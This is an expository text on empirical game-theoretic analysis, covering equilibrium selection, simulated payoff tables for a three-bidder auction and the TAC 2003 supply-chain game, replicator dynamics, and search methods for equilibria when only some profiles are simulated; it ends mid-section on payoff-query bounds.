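# Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis: Estimating a Game from Simulated Payoffs and Selecting Its Equilibria

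## Games, equilibria and the problem of choosing among them

Empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) is a way to analyze strategic situations that are too complicated to write down as equations. An analyst chooses some strategies, simulates combinations of them, and records the average payoffs in a table. The analyst then treats the table as a game and asks what rational players would do in it. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the first such tables to around 2000, in work on automated bidding and pricing. Researchers have since used the method to study auctions, cyber-security and programs that play Go and StarCraft.

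In empirical game-theoretic analysis, estimating payoffs by simulation is fairly new, but drawing conclusions from the resulting payoff table is ordinary game theory. An old difficulty therefore remains. Many games have several equilibria, and players who aim at different ones can all do badly.

### Payoffs, pure and mixed

A finite game consists of a set of players, a set of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of their strategies. A pure strategy is a full plan of action. For a bidder in a series of auctions, it specifies what to bid in every situation that might come up. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player, and a pure profile involves no randomisation.

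Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s pure strategies, and its support is the set of pure strategies with positive probability. Since players randomise independently, the chance of any particular pure profile $s$ is the product of the individual probabilities. Player $i$'s payoff from a mixed profile is then an average of pure payoffs, weighted by those chances:

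$$u_i(\sigma)=\sum_{s}\Big(\prod_{j}\sigma_j(s_j)\Big)\,u_i(s)$$

The right-hand side contains only the payoffs of pure profiles, and EGTA relies heavily on this. Even a tiny game has infinitely many mixed profiles, but their payoffs follow by arithmetic from those of the pure profiles.

Take Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or dares the other by driving straight on. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used these payoffs (the row driver's comes first):

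| | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a move, the four cells are equally likely, and each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7 + 0)/4 = 3.75.

### Equilibrium and regret

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a profile $\sigma^*$ in which every player is already playing a best response, so that for each player $i$ and each pure strategy $s_i'$,

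$$u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i}^*)\ \le\ u_i(\sigma^*)$$

where $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for the strategies of everyone except $i$. It is enough to check pure deviations. A mixed deviation earns an average of what the pure ones earn, and an average cannot beat the best of them.

Regret measures how far a profile falls short of this. Player $i$'s regret is the most that $i$ could gain by changing strategy alone, and the regret of the profile is the largest regret of any player:

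$$\epsilon(\sigma)=\max_i\Big[\max_{s_i'}u_i(s_i',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\Big]$$

A profile with regret at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium, and an exact equilibrium has regret zero. In Chicken, mutual swerving has regret 1, because either driver could get 7 instead of 6 by daring. Mutual daring has regret 2.

The table shows two of Chicken's equilibria. If Row dares, Column does best to swerve, for a payoff of 2 rather than 0. If Column swerves, Row does best to dare, for 7 rather than 6. So (dare, swerve) is an equilibrium, and by symmetry so is (swerve, dare).

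In the third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, pointed out that in equilibrium a player gives positive probability only to pure strategies that are best responses. A driver who mixes must therefore be indifferent between swerving and daring. Suppose the other driver swerves with probability $q$. Swerving earns $6q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 4q$, and daring earns $7q$. These are equal when $q = 2/3$, where each strategy earns 14/3, or about 4.67. The same calculation applies to the other driver, so both swerve two-thirds of the time and they crash one time in nine. There are no further equilibria, since a driver facing a pure strategy has only one best response, so any equilibrium in which one driver plays a pure strategy must be one of the two pure equilibria.

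Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies, and that a symmetric game always has a symmetric equilibrium. In Chicken, the symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one. Without mixed strategies, a game may have no equilibrium. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives the probability that a large game with random payoffs has a pure equilibrium as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

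Van Damme justifies equilibrium play by arguing that if a theory known to everybody recommends one strategy to each player, the recommendations must form a Nash equilibrium, because otherwise some player would gain by ignoring the recommendation. Aumann found this reasoning circular, since each player has reason to follow the recommendation only if they expect the others to follow theirs. He thought the problem was most serious in games with several equilibria. In Chicken, for example, drivers who aim for different equilibria can fail to reach one. If each aims for the equilibrium they like best, both dare and each gets 0. If each aims for the other's favourite, both swerve and each gets 6.

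### Where several equilibria do little harm

This problem does not arise in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let $u$ be the row player's payoff, which the column player wants to minimize, and let $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ be two equilibria. Row cannot gain by leaving the first, so $u(x,y) \ge u(x',y)$. Column cannot gain by leaving the second, so $u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$. Together these give $u(x,y) \ge u(x',y')$, and swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so $u(x,y) = u(x',y) = u(x',y')$. Row's payoff at $(x',y)$ is therefore both the highest Row can get against $y$ and the lowest Column can hold Row to against $x'$, so $(x',y)$ is also an equilibrium.

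Nash called this property interchangeability and reserved the word "solvable" for games that have it. Each player can pick any equilibrium without knowing which one the other has picked. Equilibria are also easier to find than in general games. The lecture notes *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) give a polynomial-time method, whereas the general problem is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no such method exists for it.

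Having several equilibria in a zero-sum game is not entirely harmless, because they can prescribe different behaviour even though their payoffs are equal. Suppose both of Row's strategies earn 0 if Column goes left, but one earns 1 and the other 5 if Column goes right. Column should go left, so any strategy Row chooses is part of an equilibrium. But if Column goes right by mistake, Row's choice determines whether Row earns 1 or 5. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran standard solvers on six small zero-sum games whose equilibria are known exactly, and found that the equilibrium reached depends on the algorithm but not on the random seed. One family of algorithms reaches the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly.

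A few games outside the zero-sum class also have interchangeable equilibria. In a security game, a defender protects some of a set of targets and an attacker picks one to hit. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that the equilibria of these games are interchangeable when both sides move at once, although the defender's payoff can differ between equilibria.

### Where they are a real problem

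Most games are not like this, and choosing an equilibrium can be difficult even when the players' interests do not conflict. In one of Nash's own examples, two players get 1 each if they match and −10 each if they don't. Both ways of matching are equally good equilibria, so a player who knows the payoffs still cannot tell which to choose. Nash added that in another of his unsolvable examples, empirical tests showed a tendency towards one of the equilibria, but nothing in the definition of equilibrium implies that tendency.

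Choosing among equilibria gets harder with more players. Facebook AI illustrated this in its announcement of the poker program Pluribus with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many evenly spaced arrangements, because rotating one gives another. If each player computes an equilibrium alone, the points they pick will probably not be evenly spaced.

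Games studied in practice can also have many equilibria. *General Social Agents* (2025) sought a single equilibrium prediction for each of 1,500 symmetric two-player games and obtained one for 1,487. Only 467 of those had a single symmetric equilibrium, and one game in the collection had 10,051.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

To choose among them, those researchers used a procedure that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had published in a 1988 book. It remains the classical attempt to pick one equilibrium for every game, and it rests on two criteria that can disagree. Van Damme shows the disagreement on a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone:

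| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are equilibria. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player prefers it, so payoff dominance favours the stag.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the safer one for players unsure of each other. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability $p$, stag earns $4p$ and hare earns $3p + 2(1-p)$, so stag is better only when $p$ exceeds 2/3. For two-player games with two strategies each, Harsanyi and Selten compare the two equilibria by multiplying the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons (stag, stag) loses 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who abandons (hare, hare) loses 2, so the product is 2 × 2 = 4, and (hare, hare) is risk-dominant.

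Van Damme and Carlsson worked out an independent argument for hare. Suppose hare yields $x$ against hare and $x + 1$ against stag, so the table above has $x = 2$, and each hunter observes $x$ with a slight error. A hunter whose reading falls at the point where hunters switch from stag to hare should think the other's reading is equally likely to fall on either side of it. Indifference then requires $4 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 + x$, so the switch comes at $x = 3/2$, which is also where the product test changes its answer. At $x = 2$, a little doubt about the payoffs is therefore enough to make both hunters choose hare.

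Harsanyi and Selten nevertheless gave payoff dominance priority, because they thought rational players can count on each other to see their common interest. Aumann objected that talking beforehand can't create this trust in this game. A hunter who plans to take the hare still prefers the other to go for the stag (3 instead of 2), so every hunter will promise "stag" whatever he or she intends, and the promise carries no information. The experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* partly support this. Agreements were fragile when players had a strict preference about what the opponent did, and even informative communication did not reliably lead to the better equilibrium. Harsanyi later changed his position in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), which uses the strength of each player's incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium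 is to emerge, and selects the most likely one. Van Damme notes that this version drops payoff comparisons altogether.

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects an equilibrium in Chicken. The drivers disagree about which pure equilibrium is better, so neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other. In both, the deviation losses are 1 for the driver who dares and 2 for the driver who swerves, so the products of the losses tie at 2. Harsanyi and Selten's full procedure has a tie-break in which players start from a provisional guess about each other and gradually adjust until guesses and plans agree. It treats identical players identically, so in Chicken it can only end at the mixed equilibrium, where each driver's expected payoff is 14/3 and they sometimes crash. This answer is consistent but unattractive, since each driver would get 6 if both swerved. Other approaches do better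 on the same payoff table by letting players act on a shared signal (correlated equilibrium) or by treating the choice as a bargain.

With more than two players, even the arguments for caution can select different equilibria. Suppose each of $n$ hunters gets 1 from hunting the stag if all of them hunt it and 0 otherwise, while hunting a hare always yields $x$. Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance selects the stag when $(1-x)^{n-1} > x$, but Carlsson and van Damme's argument from noisy payoffs selects it only when $x < 1/n$. With three hunters and a hare worth 0.35, risk dominance therefore selects the stag and the noisy-payoff argument selects the hare.

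Van Damme closes with a result by Norde and colleagues that a consistent rule for choosing among equilibria cannot reject any of them. Consistency is a reasonable requirement. It means that if some players commit to their part of a solution, the remaining parts are still a solution for everyone else. For any equilibrium of any game, there is a larger game that contains the original and whose only solution includes that equilibrium. If the extra players commit to their part of that solution, a consistent rule has to accept the equilibrium in the original game as well.

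### Why estimate a game

So far the payoffs have been given. Wellman and colleagues argue that, outside board games and card games, payoffs can rarely be specified without heavy simplification. Economists are good at reducing a market to a model they can solve, but their conclusions then depend on what they left out. For example, when three bidders compete for three goods sold one after another, the rules are short, but a strategy has to specify a bid for every possible set of private values and every history of earlier results. Its payoff is an expectation over the other bidders' possible values and bids. Except in specially constructed cases, nobody can write that payoff function down in a usable form.

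Writing a program that runs the auction is easy by comparison. Social scientists have long built such simulations, a practice called agent-based modelling, but Wellman and colleagues consider simulation alone too flexible, because almost any outcome is possible under some behaviour. Equilibrium analysis narrows the outcomes to those that rational players might produce. The analyst needs to simulate only pure strategy profiles, because the payoffs of mixed profiles are averages of the payoffs of pure ones.

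Language models have strengthened the case for estimating payoffs by simulation. In *Game of Phones* (2026), language models play telephone scammers and the "baiters" who waste scammers' time. One approach's payoff against another depends on how the conversation goes, so the researchers had to run the conversations to measure it. They modeled the contest as a zero-sum game, so linear programming can find an equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the same value. The three-bidder auction is not zero-sum, and an analyst who estimates a game like that may also have to choose among its equilibria.

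## The first empirical games, 2000–2006

A bidder in the three-bidder auction has infinitely many strategies. No analyst can simulate all of them, so EGTA begins by limiting each player to a chosen set. The game with every strategy that the simulator admits is the base game, and the game with only the chosen strategies is a restricted game. As far as Wellman and colleagues know, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models* (Armantier, Florens and Richard, 2000) was the first paper to describe a restricted game.

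Armantier, Florens and Richard later set out the theory in *Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (2008). They restrict each player to strategies with a few adjustable parameters, such as bids that follow a polynomial in the bidder's private value. They then look for a constrained strategic equilibrium, a profile from which no player gains by switching to another strategy of the same form. To estimate a player's expected payoff, they average the payoffs over many random draws of everyone's private information.

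If an equilibrium of the base game uses only permitted strategies, it is also an equilibrium of the restricted game, because removing strategies only removes ways to deviate. The converse can fail because a player might do better with a forbidden strategy. Armantier and colleagues prove that this problem disappears in the limit if the strategy space is compact and expected payoffs are continuous. As the permitted sets grow to come arbitrarily close to every strategy, any sequence of constrained equilibria has a subsequence that converges to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. The theorem doesn't measure how close any particular restricted game has come, so Armantier and colleagues suggest comparing each constrained equilibrium with the players' unconstrained best responses.

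The earliest published table of simulated payoffs that Wellman and colleagues could find is in Walsh's Michigan doctoral thesis, *Market protocols for decentralized supply chain formation* (2001). Supply chain formation is the process of settling who trades with whom, and on what terms, so that production involving several firms can go ahead (Walsh and Wellman, *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation*). In the thesis, firms bid in a combinatorial auction, which accepts bids on bundles of goods, and the result determines whether a chain forms and who belongs to it. Walsh simulated combinations of bidding strategies from one parametric family and looked for approximate equilibria among them.

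Walsh then joined a group at IBM that was simulating markets run by software agents. In 2002 they published a study of pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three strategies, the first paper to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of simulated games. Wellman's group at the University of Michigan developed the approach over the following years, starting with simultaneous auctions. Wellman (2006) named it in *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. The word "empirical" distinguished it from most game theory of the time, which was deductive.

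### An auction in ten rows

Wellman and colleagues work through the whole procedure on the three-bidder auction, which sells three identical goods. In each round the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid.

The strategies are heuristics, sensible rules of thumb that nobody has shown to be optimal. Each one starts from the bidder's marginal value, which is how much the next good would add to the value of the goods already won. For example, if a bidder values one unit at 60 and two units at 90, the first unit has a marginal value of 60, and the second has a marginal value of 30 once the first is won. Bidding the full marginal value would leave no profit from winning, so bidders bid only a fraction ρ of it. With ρ = 0.5, this bidder bids 30 for the first unit and 15 for the second. The rule is short-sighted because it ignores the chance of buying more cheaply in a later round. The analysts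 allowed ρ to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

In each run, the simulator draws the bidders' valuations at random, holds the three auctions and records each bidder's gain, which is the value of the goods won minus the price paid. The analysts ran each profile 10,000 times and averaged each bidder's gains to estimate the bidder's payoff. The table of these averages is the empirical game.

Three bidders with three strategies each have 3³ = 27 profiles, but the analysts had to simulate only ten. The game is symmetric: all bidders have the same strategies, and a bidder's payoff depends only on how many of the others play each one. It makes no difference which bidder plays 0.3 and which two play 0.5. The 2002 paper introduced a compact format for such games, the heuristic payoff table, which has one row for each way of dividing the players among the strategies:

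| Bidders at 0.3 | Each earns | Bidders at 0.5 | Each earns | Bidders at 0.7 | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.5 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 44.7 | 1 | 44.2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 39.8 | 0 | – | 1 | 28.9 |
| 1 | 36.9 | 2 | 40.9 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 32.0 | 1 | 37.6 | 1 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 28.0 | 0 | – | 2 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 3 | 36.8 | 0 | – |
| 0 | – | 2 | 33.3 | 1 | 25.6 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 29.9 | 2 | 23.9 |
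| 0 | – | 0 | – | 3 | 22.0 |

To count the rows in general, picture the $n$ players as marks in a line, with $|S|-1$ dividers separating those who use one strategy from those who use the next. Each arrangement of marks and dividers is a different row, so the number of rows is

$$\binom{n+|S|-1}{n}$$

The largest games in the 2002 paper had twenty agents and three strategies, so symmetry reduces the table from about 3.5 billion profiles to 231 rows. Twenty agents with twenty strategies would still need about 69 billion rows.

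To solve the auction, it helps to rearrange the payoffs by what the other two bidders do:

| The other two play | 0.3 earns | 0.5 earns | 0.7 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Bidding 0.7 earns the least in every row, so no equilibrium can give it positive probability. That rules out the three rows in which another bidder plays 0.7. In the remaining rows, 0.3 always earns more than 0.5, which rules out 0.5 as well. This procedure, called iterated dominance, leaves only 0.3, so everyone bidding 0.3 is the table's only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

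This argument depends partly on a small difference in estimated payoffs. Against two bidders who play 0.5, a bidder gets 36.9 by playing 0.3 and 36.8 by playing 0.5. If sampling error has reversed the true order, everyone playing 0.5 is also an equilibrium, and a much worse one for the bidders.

The result also depends on the number of bidders. With five bidders, each earns 37.6 if everyone plays 0.3, but a bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 39.2. The profile in which everyone plays 0.3 therefore has a regret of 1.6 and is no longer an equilibrium.

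### Solving the table by replicator dynamics

Iterated dominance rarely narrows a game to a single profile. For symmetric games, EGTA researchers often use replicator dynamics. Taylor and Jonker introduced it in 1978 as a model of natural selection, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. To solve a game, the method starts from a mixed strategy $\sigma$ that all players use and adjusts it step by step.

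Each step needs the expected payoff of every pure strategy $s_j$ when the other $n-1$ players all use $\sigma$. Let $c$ be a list of how many of those others end up playing each strategy. Then

$$\hat u(s_j,\sigma)=\sum_{c}\frac{(n-1)!}{c_1!\cdots c_{|S|}!}\Big(\prod_{\ell}\sigma(s_\ell)^{c_\ell}\Big)\,\hat u(s_j,c)$$

The hats mark estimates. The fraction counts the ways of assigning the strategies to the other players, so the whole sum comes straight from the rows of a heuristic payoff table. If $\bar u(\sigma)$ is the average of these payoffs, weighted by $\sigma$, the update is

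$$\sigma_{t+1}(s_j)=\sigma_t(s_j)\Big[1+\alpha\big(\hat u(s_j,\sigma_t)-\bar u(\sigma_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is a small positive step size.

In the auction, suppose everyone starts by playing each strategy with probability 1/3. Then 0.3 earns 38.8, 0.5 earns 37.2 and 0.7 earns 25.5, for an average of 33.8. With $\alpha = 0.01$, one update changes the probabilities to 0.350, 0.344 and 0.306. The probability of 0.5 rises at first because the low payoff of 0.7 reduces the average. Once 0.7 has become rare, 0.5 earns less than the average and its probability falls too, until everyone plays 0.3.

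The method can also stop at a mixture that is not an equilibrium. A strategy with probability zero stays at zero, so if everyone starts at 0.7, nothing changes, even though a bidder who switched to 0.5 would gain 7.9. Analysts therefore start from mixtures that include every strategy and check the regret of the final mixture.

In games with several equilibria, the starting point can determine which one the method finds. In the stag hunt, hunting stag earns more than hunting hare only if the other hunter hunts stag more than two-thirds of the time. The method therefore ends at hare if it starts from an even split, but at stag if it starts from 70% stag. This is partly why researchers run the method from many starting points.

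In Chicken, the kind of equilibrium that replicator dynamics finds depends on whether the analyst uses one mixture for both drivers or a separate mixture for each. With one mixture, swerving becomes more common whenever its probability is below 2/3 and less common whenever it is above. If the step size is small, every starting mixture that gives both actions positive probability leads to the mixed equilibrium, where each driver earns 14/3. This version cannot reach the pure equilibria, because in those the two drivers behave differently. With separate mixtures, suppose Column swerves slightly more than two-thirds of the time and Row slightly less. Row then earns more by daring and Column earns more by swerving, so they move further apart until Row always dares and Column always swerves.

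Replicator dynamics sometimes never settles. One example is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. When everyone uses the same mixture, the average payoff is zero, so each update multiplies a strategy's probability by 1 plus $\alpha$ times its payoff. The payoffs of rock, paper and scissors always sum to zero, so the three multipliers average 1, and their product is less than 1 unless all three are equal. The product of the three probabilities therefore shrinks at every step unless the process starts at the equilibrium. Since that product is largest at the equilibrium, where each probability is 1/3, the process moves away from it. A smaller step size slows this down but doesn't prevent it. Wellman and colleagues report that replicator dynamics usually works on the empirical games that arise in practice, but they recommend keeping another solver in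 reserve.

### The price war of 2003

Much of the early Michigan work came out of the Trading Agent Competition, in which research groups enter programs that trade against each other in a simulated market. In the 2003 supply-chain game, six agents bought components from eight suppliers, assembled PCs and sold them to customers over 220 simulated days. Many agents lost money because they built far too many PCs and then had to cut prices. In *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues traced the problem to the first day of the game.

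Suppliers set their prices by a formula. For a component with base price $b$,

$$\text{price}=b\Big(1-\tfrac12\cdot\frac{\text{uncommitted capacity}}{\text{total capacity}}\Big)$$

where both capacities cover the period up to delivery. Before anyone has ordered, all capacity is uncommitted and components cost half the base price. They are never cheaper. Customers would pay between 75% and 125% of the base price of a PC's components, so buying heavily on the first day looked like a safe profit. It also used up capacity, which made parts dearer for anyone who waited. But agents who did this had committed themselves before they knew how many PCs customers would want. If demand turned out low, the money was already spent, and it was better to sell a PC cheaply than to be left with it.

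The Michigan team had entered an agent called Deep Maize, designed to respond to demand as it developed. During the tournament they gave it a blocking tactic. On the first day it requested 85,000 units of each component from each supplier, or 170 days' worth of output, so that the supplier had little left to offer agents that asked later. Agents made an average profit of 7.0 million dollars in the semifinal heat where Deep Maize did this, and lost an average of 17.5 million in the parallel heat without it.

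The two heats had different entrants and levels of demand, so they aren't directly comparable. Across all semifinal and final games, the difference in profits was only marginally significant. Estelle and colleagues therefore built an empirical game in which all six agents were copies of Deep Maize, and each either bought aggressively on the first day or treated it like any other day. With two strategies, there are only seven profiles. They ran at least 30 games for each, at about an hour per game, and adjusted the averages for demand.

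Each additional aggressive agent reduced the group's total profit by about 20.9 million dollars. Yet the only pure equilibrium had four aggressive agents and two ordinary ones. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each agent bought aggressively with probability 0.82 and had an expected loss of 9.6 million dollars. Given the rules and these two strategies, the teams could overbuy without making a mistake, because aggressive buying was a best response when the other agents bought aggressively with that probability.

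When the researchers added an agent that always used the blocking tactic, the symmetric equilibria became profitable. There were now two, one with aggressive buying at probability 0.03 and expected profits of 5.9 million dollars, the other with probability 0.99 and profits of 7.0 million. The choice between them mattered little, because the highest regret of any symmetric mixture was about 1 million dollars with blocking, compared with 10.6 million without it. Agents also had their own incentive to block. When they could pick any of the three strategies, every pure equilibrium the researchers found had between one and three blockers.

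### When the simulator is wrong

An empirical game can misrepresent reality because its averages contain sampling error, the analyst left out strategies that real players have, or the simulator is a poor model. More runs reduce sampling error, and the analyst can add missing strategies, but neither fixes a poor simulator. With a million runs per profile, the auction table would give very accurate payoffs for the simulated auction, even if real bidders earned very different amounts.

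How serious this is depends on what the analyst wants to know. For the 2003 tournament, the simulator was the game itself, because the agents competed on that server under that pricing formula. The same is true of a program that plays Go. When language models play telephone scammers, their conversations are direct evidence about the models but only a stand-in for the behavior of human criminals.

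The tournament study is much weaker evidence about actual PC makers. The rush for components depended on a pricing formula that had suppliers offer their lowest prices before the first order. Estelle and colleagues note that people generally came to regard the formula as a design flaw, and that the organizers revised it substantially for 2004. A real supplier who expected such a rush would have good reason to charge more from the start. The equilibrium analysis was still correct for the game it described, but the seven-profile table could not have shown that the formula was unrealistic.

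One partial remedy is to change the simulator and solve the game again. The five-bidder auction shows why this is worthwhile, since adding two bidders overturned the equilibrium. In 2006 Vorobeychik and colleagues tried this on the supply-chain game by varying the cost of storage. According to Wellman and colleagues, higher costs reduced the overbuying but no reasonable cost eliminated it, so the finding that agents overbuy doesn't depend on the exact storage charge. In *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games* (2008), Kiekintveld tested the best 2006 agents against an equilibrium of the best 2005 agents under both years' rules. A later study of market manipulation solved 36 versions of a simulated financial market. But these checks cover only the changes researchers thought to make. If a simulator has no way for a supplier to break a contract, varying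 its other settings won't show whether broken contracts matter.

Defenders of EGTA can reply that a model simple enough to solve directly also loses fidelity, as Jordan, Vorobeychik and Wellman note in *Searching for Approximate Equilibria in Empirical Games* (2008). Simulation reduces that loss, because the difficulty of solving a payoff table depends on the table's size, not the simulator's complexity. For example, the empirical game for a supply chain with random demand and 220 days of trading had only seven profiles.

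This is a good reason to prefer a detailed simulator to a crude equation, but it doesn't show that the simulator is accurate. Detail can even make errors harder to notice, because a simple model has a few assumptions that anyone can read, while the pricing formula was one rule among many in a long specification. To check accuracy, the analyst needs outside evidence, such as the prices real suppliers charge. Wellman and colleagues still consider it an unsolved problem in the field to say precisely how results from one simulated game apply to the wider class of situations it is meant to represent.

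## Finding equilibria when only some profiles are simulated, 2005–2025

The auction table has only ten rows, so its analysts could simulate every one, but this soon becomes infeasible in larger games. Cassell (2014), in *Scaling Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, considers a market with 100 participants and three strategies each, which has 3¹⁰⁰ profiles, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Symmetry reduces that to 5,151 rows, but it helps less as the number of strategies grows. With ten strategies, the same market has about 4.3 trillion rows, and simulating them at one second each would take about 135,000 years.

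Checking a proposed equilibrium requires much less simulation. To compute a profile's regret, the analyst needs payoffs only for that profile and its one-player deviations. Suppose everyone in Cassell's market plays their first strategy. Each of the 100 participants has two alternatives, so the check needs only 201 profiles, even without symmetry. In the auction, three rows are enough to show that everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium.

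Mixed profiles take more simulation to check, because every combination of the strategies in the support can occur. In the symmetric market with ten strategies, a mixture of two needs 901 rows, 101 for the mixture itself and 100 for each of the eight strategies outside it. A mixture of five needs about 27 million. Equilibria that mix many strategies are therefore the hardest to confirm, and a search with a limited budget will tend to miss them.

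Finding every equilibrium generally requires simulating every profile. Cassell points out that any profile the analyst hasn't simulated could be an equilibrium or could rule out a candidate. Analysts therefore usually stop after confirming one or a few equilibria, and their search method partly determines which ones they report.

### Searching for pure equilibria

Sureka and Wurman (2005), in *Using tabu best-response search to find pure strategy nash equilibria*, start from an arbitrary pure profile and let one player at a time switch to a best response. To prevent cycling, the method keeps a "tabu" list of visited profiles or abandoned strategies and avoids them. It stops when it reaches a pure equilibrium.

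Sureka and Wurman counted the steps until the search reached an equilibrium they already knew. In an unknown game, the analyst can't recognise an equilibrium as soon as the search reaches it. Jordan and colleagues therefore changed the method to stay at a profile until it finds a player who would gain by switching strategy. If it tests every player and finds none, it confirms that the profile is an equilibrium.

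They also proposed an alternative, minimum-regret-first search. For each profile simulated so far, it keeps a lower bound on regret, equal to the largest gain among the deviations already simulated. At each step it takes the profile with the lowest bound and simulates one more deviation from it, favoring the kind of switch that has most often been profitable so far. A large gain raises the bound, and the search moves to another profile. Once the search has simulated all of a profile's deviations, the bound equals its regret.

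How much either method saves depends on the game. Jordan and colleagues first tested them on five-player games with completely random payoffs. With ten strategies per player, minimum-regret-first search had to simulate 37% of the profiles on average to confirm a pure equilibrium, and tabu search had to simulate 42%. With five strategies, both needed over half. But minimum-regret-first search found low-regret profiles much sooner, which may be all the analyst wants.

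In congestion games, where players choose among facilities and each facility's payoff depends on how many others use it, the two methods needed only 0.15% and 0.10% of the 65,536 profiles. The second figure is about 66 profiles, close to the minimum of 61 needed to confirm a pure equilibrium in these games. Following best responses always leads to an equilibrium in a congestion game, so tabu search needed little exploration to find one.

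Neither method, as Jordan and colleagues tested them, looks for mixed equilibria, and the pure equilibrium each finds can depend on the starting point and the order in which deviations are tested. In Chicken, suppose the search starts from mutual swerving and tests Row's deviation first. Row gains by daring, so the search moves to (dare, swerve). It then simulates (dare, dare), finds that daring would lower Column's payoff by 2, and confirms (dare, swerve) as an equilibrium after simulating three of the four profiles. An analyst who stops there reports the equilibrium Row prefers without having simulated the one Column prefers. If the search tests Column's deviation first, it finds the equilibrium Column prefers instead.

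### Mixed equilibria from complete subgames

To find mixed equilibria, Michigan researchers search over complete subgames, which are sets of strategies for which they have simulated every combination. *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (Wellman, Kim and Duong, 2013) describes the full procedure. The procedure finds equilibria of each of the largest complete subgames and treats them as candidates for the whole game. A strategy outside the subgame refutes a candidate if a player could gain more than a chosen tolerance by switching to it. The procedure simulates any such switches that have not yet been simulated, and confirms a candidate if none of them refutes it.

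If every candidate fails, the procedure adds the best deviation to the failed candidate's support and simulates the profiles missing from that larger subgame. This can also fail, because the larger subgames may all have been tried already. Suppose three players choose among A, B and C, and the only missing profile is the one where each plays a different strategy. Everyone playing A might be the equilibrium when only A and B are available, with C the best deviation. Likewise, A might be the best deviation from everyone playing B, and B the best deviation from everyone playing C. The procedure has then tried every pair of strategies, but the real equilibrium mixes all three and can't be found without the missing profile. In such cases the procedure extends a subgame arbitrarily, and in the worst case it simulates every profile.

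Even a small tolerance for regret can make the procedure stop at a candidate with much lower payoffs than another equilibrium. Suppose the auction's analysts had started with only 0.5 and 0.7. Everyone bidding 0.5 is the equilibrium of that subgame, and a bidder gains only 0.1 by deviating to 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.5, the procedure confirms this candidate, where each bidder earns 36.8, and stops after simulating five of the ten rows. With a tolerance of zero, it rejects the candidate, adds 0.3 and, after eight rows, finds the equilibrium where each bidder earns 51.5.

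Wellman, Kim and Duong used the procedure to study whether self-interested participants would follow a network-security protocol in which computers can connect only through introductions from computers they are already connected to. They evaluated between 2% and 36% of the profiles in three simulated networks. In the largest network, they confirmed eleven approximate equilibria with regret of at most 10, where payoffs generally exceeded 100,000. Servers followed the protocol in all eleven, but the share of all computers that did so ranged from 1% to 99%. If they had stopped at the first equilibrium, they could have concluded either that almost everyone would comply or that almost no one would.

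### How few profiles can be enough

These searches are not guaranteed to finish early. In *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley, Gairing and colleagues (2013) asked how many profiles an algorithm must query in the worst case if each query returns exact payoffs.

In the worst case, an algorithm must simulate every profile to find an exact equilibrium of a two-player game. The proof uses a version of matching pennies with $|S|$ strategies per player, in which Column pays Row 1 if they choose the same strategy and Row pays Column 1 otherwise. The only equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly over all strategies. If every payoff changes very slightly and the game stays zero-sum, there is still a single equilibrium that uses every strategy, but its exact probabilities depend on all the payoffs, so an algorithm that skips even one profile can't compute them.

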